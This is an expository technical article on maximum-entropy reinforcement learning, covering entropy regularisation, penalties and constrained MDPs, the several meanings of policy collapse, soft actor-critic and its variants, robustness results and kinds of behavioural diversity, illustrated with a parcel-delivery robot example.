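# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and whether entropy regularisation prevents policy collapse when penalties are imposed

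## Policies, entropy, penalties and the meanings of collapse

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, to make sequences of decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for doing its task. The maximum-entropy version also rewards it for randomness in its choices, with a weight that the designer sets. This is meant to stop the agent from settling on one way of acting before it has learned about the alternatives, and to leave it with other good options when conditions change.

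Designers often add penalties as well, for collisions, wasted energy or overlong answers. A penalty makes some actions less likely, and a heavy one can leave the agent choosing among very few. Researchers use "collapse" for several different failures in an agent's behaviour, so whether the entropy term prevents collapse under penalties depends a good deal on which failure they mean.

### States, returns and entropy

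Suppose a robot delivers parcels inside a factory. A *state* is the situation in which the agent, here the robot, must choose. In this example it is "at the depot with a parcel". An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent. The robot has four: the left aisle, the right aisle, a shortcut across the workshop floor, and parking for the day. A delivery earns a reward of 10 and parking earns nothing. The shortcut takes two moves and each aisle takes three.

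The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with a reward that comes t moves after the first move multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a delivery by the shortcut arrives on the second move and is worth 9, and a delivery by either aisle arrives on the third and is worth 8.1. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a problem made of states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from state to state.

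A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and training adjusts these probabilities. If only return matters and the agent can see the full state, a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, can achieve the best result. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) starts from this point. The robot's best deterministic policy is to take the shortcut every time.

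*Policy entropy* measures how far a policy is from such certainty. In a state s it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Four equally likely actions give ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the robot takes the shortcut 97 per cent of the time and each other action 1 per cent of the time, the entropy is about 0.17 nats, the same as for a choice among roughly 1.2 equally likely actions. A deterministic policy has entropy zero. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, an integral replaces the sum and the value can go below zero.

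Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning puts this quantity into the return. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ],

where α, the *temperature*, is the weight on entropy relative to reward. At α = 0 this is the ordinary objective; above zero, the best policy gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run value divided by α. Many training programs use something simpler, an *entropy bonus*, which adds the entropy of the current state's choice to the training loss and ignores what comes after. Suppose the left aisle opened into a hall with many equally good lanes while the right aisle stayed single-file. An entropy bonus at the depot would treat the two aisles alike. Under the maximum-entropy objective the left aisle is worth more, since the random choices available further on count towards its return. Haarnoja and colleagues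 call this distinction crucial.

### Where the method came from

Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used variants of REINFORCE, an early rule for adjusting a policy from sampled rewards, to search for the best points of a set of test functions. One variant also maximised entropy, and it did especially well on the more hierarchically organised tasks. The modern theory grew out of the problem of inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Because many preferences could explain the same routes, they looked for the distribution over routes that had the highest entropy while matching the average features of the real ones. In that distribution, routes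 with equal reward are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

An example in the same paper shows why it matters where randomness is measured. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. A model that splits probability evenly at each turn gives those two routes 25 per cent each and the other route 50 per cent, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) extended the theory to settings where information arrives step by step. Haarnoja and colleagues then applied it to neural networks, first with soft Q-learning (2017), which they tested on simulated swimming and walking robots, and then with *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). Later that year, in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou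 and colleagues added automatic tuning of the temperature towards a target entropy and trained a real four-legged robot and a robotic hand.

### Penalties, limits and bans

The robot's shortcut crosses the workshop floor, where people work. Suppose a trip across the floor causes one near miss on average, a trip down an aisle causes 0.1, and parking causes none. To keep the arithmetic short, near misses are not discounted. The designer can discourage near misses in three ways.

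The simplest method is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a *penalty weight* λ and subtracts λ times the cost from the return, so each near miss lowers the return by λ.

| Action | Return | Near misses | Net value at λ = 0.5 | Net value at λ = 1 | Net value at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left aisle | 8.1 | 0.1 | 8.05 | 8.0 | −1.9 |
| Right aisle | 8.1 | 0.1 | 8.05 | 8.0 | −1.9 |
| Shortcut | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 8.0 | −91 |
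| Park | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty is below 1, the shortcut is still the best action. Between 1 and 81 the aisles are best, and above 81 it is best for the robot never to leave the depot. A designer who sets the penalty at 100 may not have intended this, and could not predict it from the number alone.

Designers who know how many near misses they will tolerate, but not what price would bring that about, can impose a limit instead. A *constrained MDP* asks for the policy with the highest expected return J_r(π) among those whose expected cost J_c(π) is at most some limit d. Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on these problems, in the description of its publisher, Routledge, treats a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. One standard method works with the Lagrangian,

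L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

in which λ is no longer a constant. It is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price that moves during training: up while the cost exceeds the limit, down (though never below zero) while the cost is under it. The policy meanwhile adapts to the current price.

Let the limit be 0.25 near misses per trip. At λ = 0 the robot always takes the shortcut and averages one near miss per trip, so the penalty weight λ rises. When λ reaches 1, the shortcut and the aisles have the same net value. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut on one trip in six and an aisle otherwise, which gives exactly 0.25 near misses per trip and an average return of 8.25. Even if the robot uses only one of the aisles, this policy has an entropy of 0.45 nats without any entropy term in the objective. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, for a broad class of problems,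 if any policy satisfies M constraints, some optimal randomised policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. So a constraint can create a little randomness by itself. But λ alone does not determine how much, because at λ = 1 every mixture of shortcut and aisles has the same Lagrangian value, including mixtures that break the limit.

An outright ban removes the shortcut from the list of actions, so its probability is zero whatever reward it would have earned. The maximum entropy of the robot's policy at the depot then drops from ln 4 to ln 3 (1.10 nats), and raising the temperature cannot reverse this.

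### Four failures under one name

The phrase "policy collapse" has no settled meaning. *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a persistent problem of methods that train a policy directly, and tries to solve it through diversity and exploration. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it for a decline in scores when training runs for too long. In work on language models, *CE-GPPO* (2025) defines entropy collapse as an overly concentrated policy that leads to premature convergence, less varied output and worse task performance. These problems often occur together but can also occur separately, and an entropy term acts directly only on how concentrated the policy is.

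*Entropy collapse* is a fall of policy entropy to near zero during training. *A0C* (2018), which adapted the game-playing program AlphaZero to continuous actions, reports that the action distribution can narrow so far that the computation produces undefined numbers and training breaks. Adding an entropy term prevented this. For language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failed training runs, lists identical outputs and a drop in entropy from 0.4 to below 0.05 as typical early signs. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) suggests that entropy collapse may be one of the central challenges in scaling up the later stages of language-model training, and adds that the classical remedies make optimisation unstable or hold back reward.

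Low entropy is not always a fault, though. The robot might take the left aisle on every morning shift and the right aisle on every afternoon shift. Because the shift is part of the state, the policy would have zero entropy in every state, yet the robot would still use both routes and deliver every parcel.

*Mode collapse* is the loss of distinct kinds of behaviour or answer, regardless of how random single steps are. If the robot always enters the left aisle and then picks evenly among four lanes on each of its two remaining moves, its entropy averages 0.92 nats over the trip. That looks healthy on a training chart, but the robot has only one route left. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, notes that a policy can be random at every step and still stay within a small region of the state space, while a policy with little step-by-step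 randomness can produce varied trajectories. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising return drives this loss even between outcomes with equal rewards, because a common outcome receives larger updates, which make it more common. On this account, entropy terms reduce the effect but do not remove its cause.

*Performance collapse* is a sudden and lasting fall in task success during training. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, produced it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that tries to limit how far each round of training moves the policy. They trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks, and varied how many passes the algorithm made over each batch of experience. More passes sped up the damage, and performance collapsed in three of the games and three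 of the robot tasks. In a collapsed network, most of the neurons in the last hidden layer had gone inactive, so the network could no longer tell one state from another and gave the same near-uniform distribution over actions everywhere. Because the entropy of this distribution was already high, an entropy bonus would have had nothing to correct, and a designer monitoring only entropy would have missed the collapse. The remedy for the slower decline in *Weight Clipping*, a bound on the size of the network's weights, was unrelated to entropy.

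The last failure is *retreat* into a policy that is safe but useless. With a penalty of 100 per near miss, the robot parks. If it trained with that penalty from the start, it may never have delivered anything, so its success rate has not fallen. Parking is also the best it can do on the objective it was given. The policy can still have plenty of entropy, because if the robot picks uniformly at random among four parking bays each morning, that choice has an entropy of 1.39 nats.

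Distinguishing these meanings of collapse matters in practice because the remedies differ. *What Broke & Why* lists two failures besides entropy collapse. In one, all the sampled answers to a question pass or all fail, so comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from. In the other, a run stays stable for about 80 steps and then fails because the learning rate was never lowered. It prescribes an entropy bonus only for entropy collapse. For the other two failures, it prescribes changes to the choice of training questions and to the learning-rate schedule.

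### Constraint pressure and the question in three parts

"Constraint pressure" is not an established technical term either, but it can be defined by comparing two actions in the same state. It is the size of the difference in their costs, multiplied by λ, relative to both the difference in their rewards and the temperature α. The penalty weight λ alone cannot measure it, because doubling every reward would halve the effect of the same λ.

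The shortcut and an aisle differ by 0.9 in both cost and return. At λ = 1, the pressure relative to reward is therefore exactly 1, and the penalty cancels the shortcut's advantage. The pressure relative to temperature is 3 at a temperature of 0.3 but only 0.3 at a temperature of 3, where the robot would still choose almost evenly between the routes. When two actions earn the same reward, any difference in penalty determines which ranks higher, and only the temperature limits its effect on the policy.

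With penalties included, the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost plus α times entropy. Whether entropy regularisation prevents collapse then becomes three questions, and a favourable answer to one does not settle the others.

The rewards, costs, λ and α determine the best policy under this combined objective. One can therefore calculate its entropy, and so tell whether it stays spread out, before any training takes place.

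Training may not reach that policy. The agents that Moalla and colleagues studied ended up choosing almost uniformly in every state because their networks had stopped working, which nobody could have predicted by calculating the optimal policy. A multiplier that changes during training adds another difficulty, because the optimal policy shifts while the agent is still learning it.

The randomness that survives in a policy may not be useful diversity. A robot that always takes the left aisle can still have high entropy because it weaves between lanes or picks a different parking bay every morning. If a pallet blocks that aisle, the robot will not deliver the parcel.

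## How an entropy term changes the learned policy

Even without penalties, a policy trained on reward alone tends to concentrate on one action, sometimes the wrong one. An entropy term changes both the policy that maximises the objective and how quickly training approaches it. These effects are easiest to see in a problem with a single state.

### Why reward alone concentrates a policy

Most training programs compute a policy from scores called *logits*, written θ(s, a), and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function: π(a|s) is exp θ(s, a) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions. Policy-gradient training moves the logits in whatever direction raises the expected return. With only one state, the push on the logit of action a is proportional to

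π(a) [ r(a) − average reward of the current policy ].

The term in brackets is the action's *advantage*. Because this is multiplied by π(a), an action the agent rarely takes gets only a small update, however good it is.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, trained a softmax policy on a problem with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They used exact gradients, so sampling error could not affect the result. The initial probabilities were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, which gives an average reward of 0.149. The best action therefore has an advantage of 0.851 and the second-best has 0.751. But the second-best action is five times as likely, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. The policy drifted towards that action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. When they swapped the two small probabilities,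 the policy was close to the best one after 100 updates.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping. Once nearly all the probability is on the second-best action, occasional use of the worst action lowers the average reward below 0.9, the second-best action's reward. The second-best action then has a positive advantage and almost all the probability, so its logit can grow faster than that of the best action, which has very little. In their simulations, escape time grew faster than 1/Δ, where Δ is the reward gap between the two best actions, so escape was slowest when their rewards were nearly equal.

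Convergence can be far slower in problems with many states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem in which, for a long initial stretch, the logit of the best action in the later states keeps falling while the logits of the other actions rise. Convergence to the best policy is still guaranteed in the limit. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends that guarantee to policies with a simple form of parameter sharing, though the constant in the convergence rate can become prohibitively large.

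Even a run that finds the best action never quite reaches the best policy. That policy is deterministic, and a softmax reaches a probability of one only when its parameters go to infinity, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out. Nothing in the reward objective stops the logits from growing.

### Turner's case against the update equation

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn argue that a policy can collapse because of how it is updated. They consider a language model that has produced "We had a" and can continue with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The program keeps an estimate of the state's value, which starts at 0 and is reset to the latest reward after each try. The model first tries "wedding". The reward is 1 above the estimate, an advantage of 1, and the probability of "wedding" rises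 from 50 to 73 per cent. The model then tries "party", whose reward is 0.5 below the new estimate, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82 per cent. The estimate is now 0.5, so a second "party" changes nothing, but the next "wedding" again exceeds the estimate and is reinforced. This cycle can repeat forever, so a modest difference in reward can reinforce "wedding" without limit.

Turner's remedy compares each reward with the value predicted for that particular action. Once the predictions are right, the updates stop. In the example, the policy settles at about 62 per cent "wedding" and 38 per cent "party". Maximum-entropy training at a temperature of 1 would give the same probabilities, although the remedy contains no entropy term.

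Einhorn tested the modified rule on a three-layer transformer playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned the best strategy, which alternates between cooperating and defecting. The modified rule avoided a pure strategy, but its results varied between trials, and it tended to drift over time, perhaps towards choosing uniformly at random. If it does end there, it has avoided collapse but lost what it learned about the task. Turner says in a later footnote that evidence has persuaded him that training on human feedback is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had thought.

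Several commenters disputed the diagnosis. One said that the oscillation comes from estimating the value with a constant learning rate, and that the underlying problem is insufficient exploration. Turner replied that his rule converges even at a constant learning rate. A second commenter preferred entropy or KL penalties because their optimal policies are easy to reason about. A third asked about a choice between saving a life and committing a murder, where the designer wants the policy to collapse completely onto one option.

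The exact-gradient results settle part of this dispute by showing that collapse does not require oscillation. Mei and colleagues' policies concentrated even though there was no value estimate to oscillate. Turner is right, though, that ordinary updates have no stopping point short of certainty, so a designer who wants one has to change the objective or the update.

### The best policy with an entropy term

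Take one state and K actions with rewards r(a). The maximum-entropy agent chooses probabilities to maximise

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − α Σₐ π(a) ln π(a),

on the condition that they add up to one. With a multiplier μ for that condition, setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

r(a) − α ln π(a) − α − μ = 0.

So ln π(a) is r(a)/α plus a constant that is the same for every action. Choosing the constant to make the probabilities add up to one yields

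π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/α).

Because the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, this solution is the only maximum. The odds between two actions depend only on their reward difference divided by α, so actions with equal rewards are equally likely at every temperature above zero. Substituting the solution into the objective gives α ln Σₐ exp(r(a)/α), a softened maximum that exceeds the largest reward by at most α ln K.

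With many states, the agent faces the same problem in each one, except that the long-run value Q(s, a) takes the place of the immediate reward. The solution satisfies the *soft Bellman equations*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Here s′ is the next state and E averages over the states the action may lead to. The *soft value* V(s) includes the entropy the agent will collect later as well as the reward. As α goes to zero, it approaches the V(s) of the ordinary Bellman equation, which is the largest Q(s, a).

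These formulas imply a floor under every probability. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, no action in the one-state problem can have a probability below exp(−R/α)/K. Now suppose there are many states, each with K actions, and the task never ends. A uniformly random policy guarantees a soft value of at least (r_min + α ln K)/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better than (r_max + α ln K)/(1 − γ). The entropy parts cancel, so two Q-values in the same state differ by at most R/(1 − γ), and the floor is

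exp(−R / ((1 − γ)α)) / K.

This rules out a deterministic optimum, but the minimum probability it guarantees each action can be too small to matter in practice. With four actions, R = 1 and α = 0.1, this floor is about 1 in 88,000 when there is only one state. With many states and γ = 0.9, it is about 10⁻⁴⁴, and no training run would sample an action that rare. A penalty that widens the range of rewards lowers the floor further.

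Mei and colleagues prove that every action's probability also stays above some positive floor throughout training, if the gradients are exact and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The floor keeps every action's logit responsive, and the gap to the best achievable objective then shrinks exponentially with the number of updates. Without the entropy term, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/t after t updates, and they prove that plain softmax policy gradient cannot improve on that rate.

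However, the faster convergence is to the softmax policy, which still puts some probability on worse actions. One way to remove this bias is to train with entropy first and then switch it off. Mei and colleagues' bound for the first stage grows with exp(1/α), so a small α keeps the bias small but can make the guaranteed convergence very slow. They also tried lowering α gradually but could not complete the proof.

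Mei and Osband escape the trap without an entropy term. They weight each part of the gradient by a factor that grows with the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal, −ln π(a). This nearly eliminates the influence of rare, bad actions, which otherwise reinforce the second-best choice. In an image-labelling task, they first trained networks towards a wrong digit for up to 10,000 steps. Their method then recovered equally well however long the bad training had lasted, while the error of ordinary policy gradient rose with the length of that training. The guarantee fails when states share parameters. In a counterexample where one action earns 10 in one state and loses 100 in another, the method keeps choosing that action about 12 per cent of the time, although the best policy with shared parameters never chooses it. Where the guarantee holds, the method converges to a deterministic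 policy, so it solves the problem of slow escape but does not preserve diversity.

### Entropy in the loss and entropy in the return

An entropy bonus and entropy in the return differ by one term in the program. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and PPO use the bonus. The agent collects experience, and a part of the program called the *critic* estimates advantages from the task reward alone. Each update then makes actions with positive advantage more likely and pushes the policy towards higher entropy in the states just visited. When these two effects balance in a state, the policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), but Q includes only task reward.

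Soft Q-learning trains Q on the soft Bellman equations and draws actions from the resulting softmax. Soft actor-critic, or SAC, trains a separate policy network, the *actor*, alongside the critic. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, set out its update, which amounts to the following steps:

1. Draw past transitions (s, a, r, s′) from a store of experience.
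2. Sample an action a′ from the current policy at s′, and move the critic's Q(s, a) towards r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)].
3. Adjust the actor to raise the average of Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) over actions that it samples itself.
4. Adjust α so that the average entropy approaches a chosen target.

The term −α ln π(a′|s′) in step 2 makes earlier decisions account for future entropy. Without it, step 3 still keeps the actor random, but the method is an actor-critic with an entropy bonus.

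The delivery robot example shows how much this term can matter. Suppose again that the left aisle opens into a hall with four equally good lanes on each of the two remaining moves, and that the other choices at the depot leave no later decisions. The left aisle's future entropy, discounted at γ = 0.9, is (0.9 + 0.81) ln 4, or 2.37 nats.

| Action | Task return | Bonus, α = 0.3 | Bonus, α = 1 | In the return, α = 0.3 | In the return, α = 1 |
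|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left aisle | 8.1 | 4.5% | 22.4% | 33.7% | 75.6% |
| Right aisle | 8.1 | 4.5% | 22.4% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Shortcut | 9.0 | 90.9% | 55.1% | 63.2% | 17.4% |
| Park | 0 | about 0% | under 0.01% | about 0% | under 0.01% |

With a bonus, the robot prefers the shortcut at both temperatures. With entropy in the return, it prefers the left aisle once α exceeds about 0.38, because the entropy from choosing among lanes then outweighs the 0.9 of lost return. The probabilities at the depot become more lopsided as the robot uses the right aisle less, although the total randomness over the trip is worth more. So including entropy in the return can reduce randomness at one decision in exchange for more at later ones.

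### What the experiments attribute to each part

Researchers have credited entropy terms with better exploration, easier optimisation and more robust policies. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, isolated the effect on optimisation. Their agent started in one corner of a five-by-five grid, with a good reward in one corner and a better one in another. They computed gradients exactly from the rules of the grid, so training had no sampling noise and required no exploration. About 25 per cent of randomly initialised policies still ended up at the worse reward. Adding an entropy term whose weight decreased during training reduced this to zero.

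The ordinary objective was almost flat around the bad solution, and no random change to the parameters improved it. When the entropy term was added, many random changes improved the objective. Exploration, in the sense of finding unknown rewards, cannot explain this because the exact gradient already included both rewards.

They then tested simulated robots, setting the spread of the random actions directly instead of adding an entropy term. On Hopper and Walker, where a legged robot learns to move forward, the more random policies earned two to eight times as much final reward as the least random one. The best learning rate was also ten times larger at a standard deviation of 1 than at 0.1. On a third robot, HalfCheetah, the final rewards were similar at every setting, even though its simulated world is much like that of the other two, so the benefit is hard to predict from a task's appearance.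 The researchers averaged five runs per setting and caution that this supports only broad conclusions.

Yu and colleagues asked whether SAC needs future entropy, using two variants. SACLite drops the entropy term from the critic's target but keeps it in the actor, while SACZero keeps future entropy but subtracts its running average. Future entropy can discourage an agent from finishing a task, as a chain of five positions shows. Each move carries a penalty of 0.05 until the agent reaches the last position, which ends the episode. A random policy has an entropy of about 0.7 nats, so at α = 0.2 each move also brings a bonus of 0.14, and the agent is better off wandering than finishing. With α fixed, SAC hardly made any progress, while both variants succeeded. The researchers call this effect *reward inflation*, and it arises because an agent collects entropy only while the episode lasts.

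The same thing happened in a two-legged walking task. Partway through training, the SAC robot did the splits and stayed there until the time limit, accumulating entropy bonuses. Both variants quickly abandoned this posture.

Across a broad set of control tasks, with nine runs per method, SACLite generally matched or beat SAC. It was much better on three of eight tasks from the DeepMind control suite and almost the same on the other five. SAC was clearly worse on two of four robot-arm tasks, even though those tasks have no early ending that could inflate rewards. Subtracting the average brought SAC roughly level with SACLite on one and closed part of the gap on the other, which suggests that the critic's target had been shifting as the entropy changed. The two methods performed similarly on four standard locomotion tasks. In six navigation tasks with a limit on safety violations, SAC learned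 more slowly than SACLite, and it had trouble meeting the limit on the two that involved pushing a box. The researchers conclude that the entropy term in the actor accounts for most, and perhaps all, of the benefit.

Choe and Kim (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, reach a different conclusion by keeping future entropy but limiting how far ahead it counts. Their method, EAPO, estimates future entropy separately, with its own discount factor, and adds the resulting entropy advantage to PPO's usual advantage in place of PPO's entropy bonus. They illustrate the need for this on a small grid where the shortest path takes 10 moves. When they simply added entropy to PPO's reward, the average path took 10.03 moves at a temperature of 0.002 and 147.58 at 0.003. EAPO with an entropy discount of 0.9 still averaged 11.84 moves at 0.004.

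Choe and Kim compared EAPO with PPO on 16 video games with randomly generated levels, training on 200 levels and testing on 100 unseen ones, with ten runs per setting. EAPO's average normalised score was 0.54, against 0.42 for PPO with the better of two entropy bonuses. Gains on four simulated-robot tasks were modest. In a game where the agent must find a key and open a door, EAPO succeeded in all ten runs and PPO in three, but both methods were very sensitive to their shared settings.

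The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues removed entropy from SAC, which had discounted it at the same rate as the task reward. Choe and Kim's EAPO scored best on the games with an entropy discount of 0.8, which gives entropy ten moves ahead about a tenth of the weight of immediate entropy. Both groups found that entropy summed over a long episode can outweigh the task reward. Choe and Kim also tested performance on unseen levels, where variety may help more than it does in the training environment. However, EAPO has extra settings to tune, and Choe and Kim tuned them on three of the 16 games.

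### Robustness to changed rewards and dynamics

A policy that has learned several routes should cope better when one is blocked. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved worst-case versions of this intuition in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. In their theorems, an adversary inspects the policy and then changes the rewards or the *dynamics*, the probabilities that actions lead to particular new states. The theorems specify how large a change the policy can withstand.

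The maximum-entropy objective equals the worst-case return over a particular set of altered reward functions, provided that the rewards are finite and the policy gives every action some probability. In one example, two actions are worth 2 and 1, and an adversary may choose any new rewards r̃ for which the average of exp(r − r̃) over the two actions is at most 1. Its best attack lowers the reward of the action the agent prefers and raises the other. This reduces the expected reward of a policy with entropy H by exactly ln 2 − H. Always taking the better action earns 2 normally and 1.31 in the worst case. The softmax policy at α = 1 earns less normally (1.73) but more in the worst case (1.62).

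The theorem on dynamics needs more. Rewards must be positive, the randomness of the environment must have finite entropy, and the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward than the one the designer cares about. For an episode of T steps this is

(1/T) ln r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a),

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. The maximum-entropy objective on this reward then gives a lower bound on the worst-case performance under changed dynamics. With discrete actions, the adversary's budget for changes is at least as large as the policy's entropy summed over the episode. A more random policy therefore comes with a guarantee against a wider set of changes.

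These conditions limit how far the result applies to ordinary training. Few designers use the pessimistic reward, and computing it requires knowledge of the dynamics unless the environment is equally noisy everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. The set of changes they consider also differs from those in standard robust control, so guarantees from that field do not carry over. Their earlier *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of reward functions, some reward makes the maximum-entropy policy the robust one. But the proof uses the logarithm of the robust policy as that reward, so constructing it requires solving the robust problem first.

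The benefit appeared in simulation but depended on the entropy weight. When the researchers moved the hole in a peg-insertion task by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded. Neither policy succeeded with larger shifts. When they displaced a puck partway through a pushing task, only the policy with the largest entropy weight withstood the bigger displacements.

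Another experiment used a navigation task with penalised regions near the start. Because an entropy term lets a policy act randomly where doing so loses little reward, the maximum-entropy policy had low entropy beside those regions and higher entropy afterwards. It often got around an obstacle that appeared only at test time. An ordinary policy with independent Gaussian noise added to its actions could also get around the obstacle, but only by straying into the penalised regions.

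This robustness does not seem to require entropy in the return. Yu and colleagues built a similar navigation task and added an L-shaped obstacle at test time. Over 500 episodes, SAC averaged a return of 9.46 and SACLite averaged 9.68. A policy can therefore handle a changed environment without having trained on future entropy, though one task is not enough to establish that SAC and SACLite are equally robust in general.

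An entropy term can make a policy more robust to noise even after the term is removed partway through training. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO controllers for two chaotic systems, ten at each of five entropy weights, including zero. The weight fell to zero a quarter of the way through training, so all the controllers had the same objective, without entropy, for the rest. The researchers then added noise to the controllers' observations. On the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, controllers with higher initial entropy weights lost less performance. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable waves, moderate weights helped, but the highest one reversed the trend.

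The entropy term had disappeared well before training ended, so it must have acted by steering training towards different solutions. The network weights support this. They tended to be smaller in the more robust controllers, and on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation they grew again at the highest entropy weight. Smaller weights generally make a controller's output less sensitive to small input errors, which helps with noisy sensors but does not mean the controller has learned a second route.

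## Which kinds of diversity an entropy term preserves

An entropy term acts on the probabilities of single actions. Designers usually want diversity on a larger scale, such as several routes to a goal, wide coverage of a building, or answers with different content. The delivery robot that weaved between lanes had high action entropy even though it always took the left aisle.

### Actions, routes, places and meanings

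In a hypothetical maze, two doors at the entrance open into separate corridors, each ten squares long and four lanes wide, that end at the same exit. The agent picks a door and then picks any of the four lanes for each of its next ten squares. Every path takes the same time and earns the same reward.

One policy always takes the left door and then picks lanes at random. Every run goes down the same corridor, even though ten of the policy's eleven decisions have the maximum entropy of ln 4. Another policy chooses each door with equal probability and then always keeps to the first lane. It uses both corridors equally, although only the door decision has any entropy. The table gives all values in nats.

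| Policy | Average action entropy | Entropy of exact paths | Entropy of corridor choice | Entropy of squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door, random lanes | 1.26 | 13.86 | 0 | 3.69 |
| Random door, fixed lane | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Random door, random lanes | 1.32 | 14.56 | 0.69 | 4.38 |

Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the maximum-entropy objective maximises the entropy of whole trajectories. This is true in the maze, where a trajectory is an exact sequence of squares and there are 1,048,576 possible paths down the left corridor. The entropy of exact paths equals the entropy of the corridor choice plus the average entropy of the path within a corridor, and the objective includes only this sum. An agent that gives up the right corridor therefore loses 0.69 of 14.56 nats of entropy, less than 5 per cent.

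The objective can even make the agent almost never take a route. Suppose the right corridor is a single lane, where the agent has no choices, and there is no discounting. All paths still earn the same reward, so the best maximum-entropy policy makes them equally likely and takes the right corridor about once in a million runs. Changing the temperature does not change this probability, because when rewards are equal it depends only on the number of paths.

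State coverage is another, separate kind of diversity. In the original maze, the policy that never enters the right corridor visits 40 of the 80 squares, while the policy that uses both corridors visits only 20.

In text generation, each action is a token, which is a word or part of a word, and two answers can mean the same thing while sharing hardly any tokens. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) measured variety in both wording and meaning in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that they trained on chat prompts against a learned reward. With RLOO, a common training algorithm, the score for variety in short word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.514, while the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192. The number of functionally distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.88, a change within the margin of error.

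### Why a Gaussian policy keeps one good action

The policy's mathematical form limits the diversity it can preserve. A softmax over a short list of actions can represent any set of positive probabilities. For continuous actions, SAC normally samples from a single Gaussian whose mean and spread the network outputs.

Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar. It can steer to −1 or to +1, but anything near 0 ends in a collision. The maximum-entropy target, proportional to exp(Q/α), then has two peaks. SAC looks for the Gaussian π that is closest to this target p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

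KL(π‖p) = average under π of [ln π(a) − ln p(a)].

The divergence becomes very large if π puts probability where p has almost none. Suppose each peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Gaussian that matches only one peak has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A Gaussian with the same mean and spread as the whole target has a divergence of about 18 nats, because it often produces actions that steer into the pillar. The best Gaussian therefore covers only one of the two good actions, and the entropy term only controls how widely it spreads around that action.

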